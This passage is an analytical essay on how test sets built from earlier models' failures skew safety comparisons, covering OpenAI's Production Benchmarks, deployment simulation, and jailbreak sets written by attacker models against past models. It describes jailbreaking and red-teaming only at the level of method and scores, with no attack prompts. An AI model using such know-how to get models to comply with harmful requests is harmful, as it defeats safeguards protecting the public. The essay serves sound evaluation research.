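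Their simplified model of the process gives the reliability formula again. If *n* people judge each image, and the candidates' true approval rates follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, a share *n* ÷ (*n* + *a* + *b*) of the new set has the intended difficulty, and the rest is no better than the unfiltered pool. With ten judges and both parameters equal to 2, as in one of their illustrations, that share is 71%.

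### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

OpenAI publishes results from a test set of this kind in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built the set, called Production Benchmarks, from difficult real conversations, focusing on cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The scores below are the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules, and the last row is a simple average of all nine categories in the card.

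| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.706 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 0.822 |
| Hate | 0.808 | 0.927 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Violence | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.846 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 |
| Average of nine | 0.893 | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.918 |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, eight of the nine scores rose, and the ninth, extremism, was already perfect. After GPT-5.2, scores moved in both directions. This pattern would be expected if many of the prompts came from failures by GPT-5.1 or similar models and the later models were no safer. A real improvement in GPT-5.2 would produce the same pattern, and the table is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The rise in the harassment score from 0.706 to 0.822 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.2 is less likely than GPT-5.1 to produce harassment in ordinary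 use.

Extremism shows the opposite pattern. Three perfect scores on a set built around failures suggest that the failures came from other models, that they were partly due to chance, or that the original responses were poor without breaking the rules. A perfect score also leaves the next model no room to improve. OpenAI's published extremism scores are consistent with a set of 53 conversations, in which case GPT-5.5 failed four. If two models are equally safe and have four failures between them, one model will have all four about 12% of the time, so a gap like this is unremarkable across nine categories. Three perfect scores in a row make chance a less convincing explanation, although related models probably pass the same prompts for the same reasons.

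Grader errors can also enter such a set. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's lower score in the hate category to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. If a grader wrongly marks one model's translation as a failure and the prompt is added to the test set, that prompt may lower the score of every later model that translates the text.

### Estimates from ordinary traffic

GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the benchmark's harassment prompts. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of conversation turns in ordinary traffic would break its harassment rules, a rate roughly 320 times lower. Selection for difficulty explains only part of that gap, because the traffic estimate counts every turn and most conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

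OpenAI made the traffic estimate by taking past conversations with GPT-5.4, replacing the last response with one from GPT-5.5, and grading the new responses automatically. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this method deployment simulation. The method avoids the selection described above because nobody picks the conversations for their failures. The simulation is imperfect because the earlier turns contain GPT-5.4's responses, and users might have written something else to GPT-5.5.

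*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time in categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They also outperformed forecasts based on conversations chosen to be adversarial.

The absolute rates are less reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, would break the harassment rules in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, about a sixth of the 56 estimated for GPT-5.5. Between the two estimates, OpenAI changed its method so much that it considers the older estimates impossible to check fairly. When it simulated both models with the new method, their overall rates of rule-breaking were about the same, and harassment was not among the significant changes.

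The simulation and the benchmark built from past failures also showed changes in different categories. On the Production Benchmarks, the GPT-5.6 models did about as well as their predecessors except on gore. In the simulation, disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and bad responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of categories, so one of those changes could easily be a false positive.

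OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, reports another disagreement between test scores and online results. In a test of simulated conversations about self-harm, also built around past failures, the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901, against 0.967 for the model it replaced. The drop was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm in its online experiments. The old model's score had risen sharply from 0.852 one update earlier, so that model may have been unusually well suited to this test. Alternatively, the new model may really be worse in hard cases that were too rare to show up online.

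The same update allows a rough check on the size of the selection effect. OpenAI measured factual errors on two sets of conversations, one that users of earlier models had flagged for errors and one that represented ordinary fact-heavy conversations. If selection exaggerated the progress, errors should have fallen more on the flagged set. But GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on both sets, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made roughly 30% fewer on both. Either the selection effect was small here, or most of the flagged errors came from models older than GPT-5.5 Instant, in which case the set would not be biased much against GPT-5.5 Instant.

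### Jailbreaks written against earlier models

The selection is more direct in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse. OpenAI instructed attacker models to jailbreak its past models and collected the attackers' prompts into a fixed test. The table shows the percentage of attacks that each model refused when tested without the additional filters OpenAI uses in its products.

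| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 |

OpenAI says the older models' low scores are "expected", because it designed the prompts to jailbreak them. The card gives 95% confidence intervals, such as 3.6% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8%. These intervals account for chance but not for how the prompts were selected. Adding more prompts from the same attackers would narrow the intervals without making the comparison fairer.

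Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had not used to train Astra. These held-out prompts test whether Astra learned something more general than how to recognise the prompts it saw in training. It seems to have done so, since it failed on only 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. Even if all those failures were in the held-out half, Astra refused nearly 95% of that half.

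But the held-out attacker does not remove the selection, because OpenAI designed the whole set against earlier models. An attack that Astra never saw in training can still exploit a weakness specific to GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with different weaknesses could score well on both halves without being more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparing Astra with GPT-6 Sol is fairer, since the prompts targeted neither model. Astra leads by 5 to 17 points, far less than its lead of up to 92 points over GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between these leads doesn't show how much of the larger one is due to selection, because GPT-6 Sol is probably much more robust than the older models.

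Other tests in the card suggest that much of Astra's improvement is real. In one, attackers adapt to each model's responses over several turns, so they can look for Astra's weaknesses as well as the older models'. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test too. However, OpenAI derived the attackers from its earlier red-teaming, so their general strategies may still suit older models better.

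SecureBio, an outside group, used its own set of biology requests and found a smaller gain. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. SecureBio tested the models with their extra safeguards and did not measure resistance to the same jailbreaks, so its 17-point gain is not a corrected version of the 90-point gain.

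Such caveats are easily lost when a figure appears elsewhere. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but does not mention that the prompts were designed against earlier models.

The newest card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), appeared on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and then changed when the two new models refuse high-risk requests. Prompts chosen for an older model's failures tend to make its successor look better than it is, so such selection is unlikely to explain a decline.

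### Catching old failures and comparing models fairly

A set of past failures is good for checking whether an old fault has come back. Programmers call this regression testing, where "regression" means the return of an old fault, not regression to the mean. OpenAI ran earlier jailbreaks on Astra for this purpose and found no material regressions, which showed only that the old attacks no longer worked. When OpenAI searched for new techniques, it still found jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and it then added protections against them.

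The right baseline for a regression test is the repaired model's failure rate, not the broken model's. If a repaired model still fails each of 200 old prompts 5% of the time, about ten will fail on any given run even if the model hasn't gotten worse. The team can rerun each failed prompt five times. A prompt with a 5% failure rate will fail at least three of the five reruns about 0.1% of the time, while one whose failure rate has returned to 80% will do so about 94% of the time.

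To find out which of two models is safer, the team needs to test them side by side on fresh prompts. In the example above, that test would give each model a failure rate of 20%. If the team has only a set of old failures, it can at least report which models produced them and put more weight on comparisons between other models.

Another option is to select equally against both models, by taking 100 failures from each and rerunning all 200 prompts on both. In the example, both models then fail about 51% of the prompts. The absolute rate is still far too high, but the false improvement disappears.

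Equal selection works there because both models fail in the same way. It would mislead if one model had a one in five chance of failing any prompt, while another always failed a fifth of the prompts and never failed the rest. Both would have an overall failure rate of 20%. But on a test set drawn half from each model's past failures, the first would fail 20% and the second 60%, assuming their failures are unrelated, because the second would fail every prompt it had failed before.

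Unselected prompts avoid this problem, but a team can need a very large number of them. If harassment occurs in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns, a team would need about 550,000 turns per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had halved the rate. The team can use fewer prompts if it chooses conversations by what the user asks, for example with a classifier that finds requests about harassment. This raises the failure rate without favouring either model, provided the team sets the rule before it sees the models' responses.
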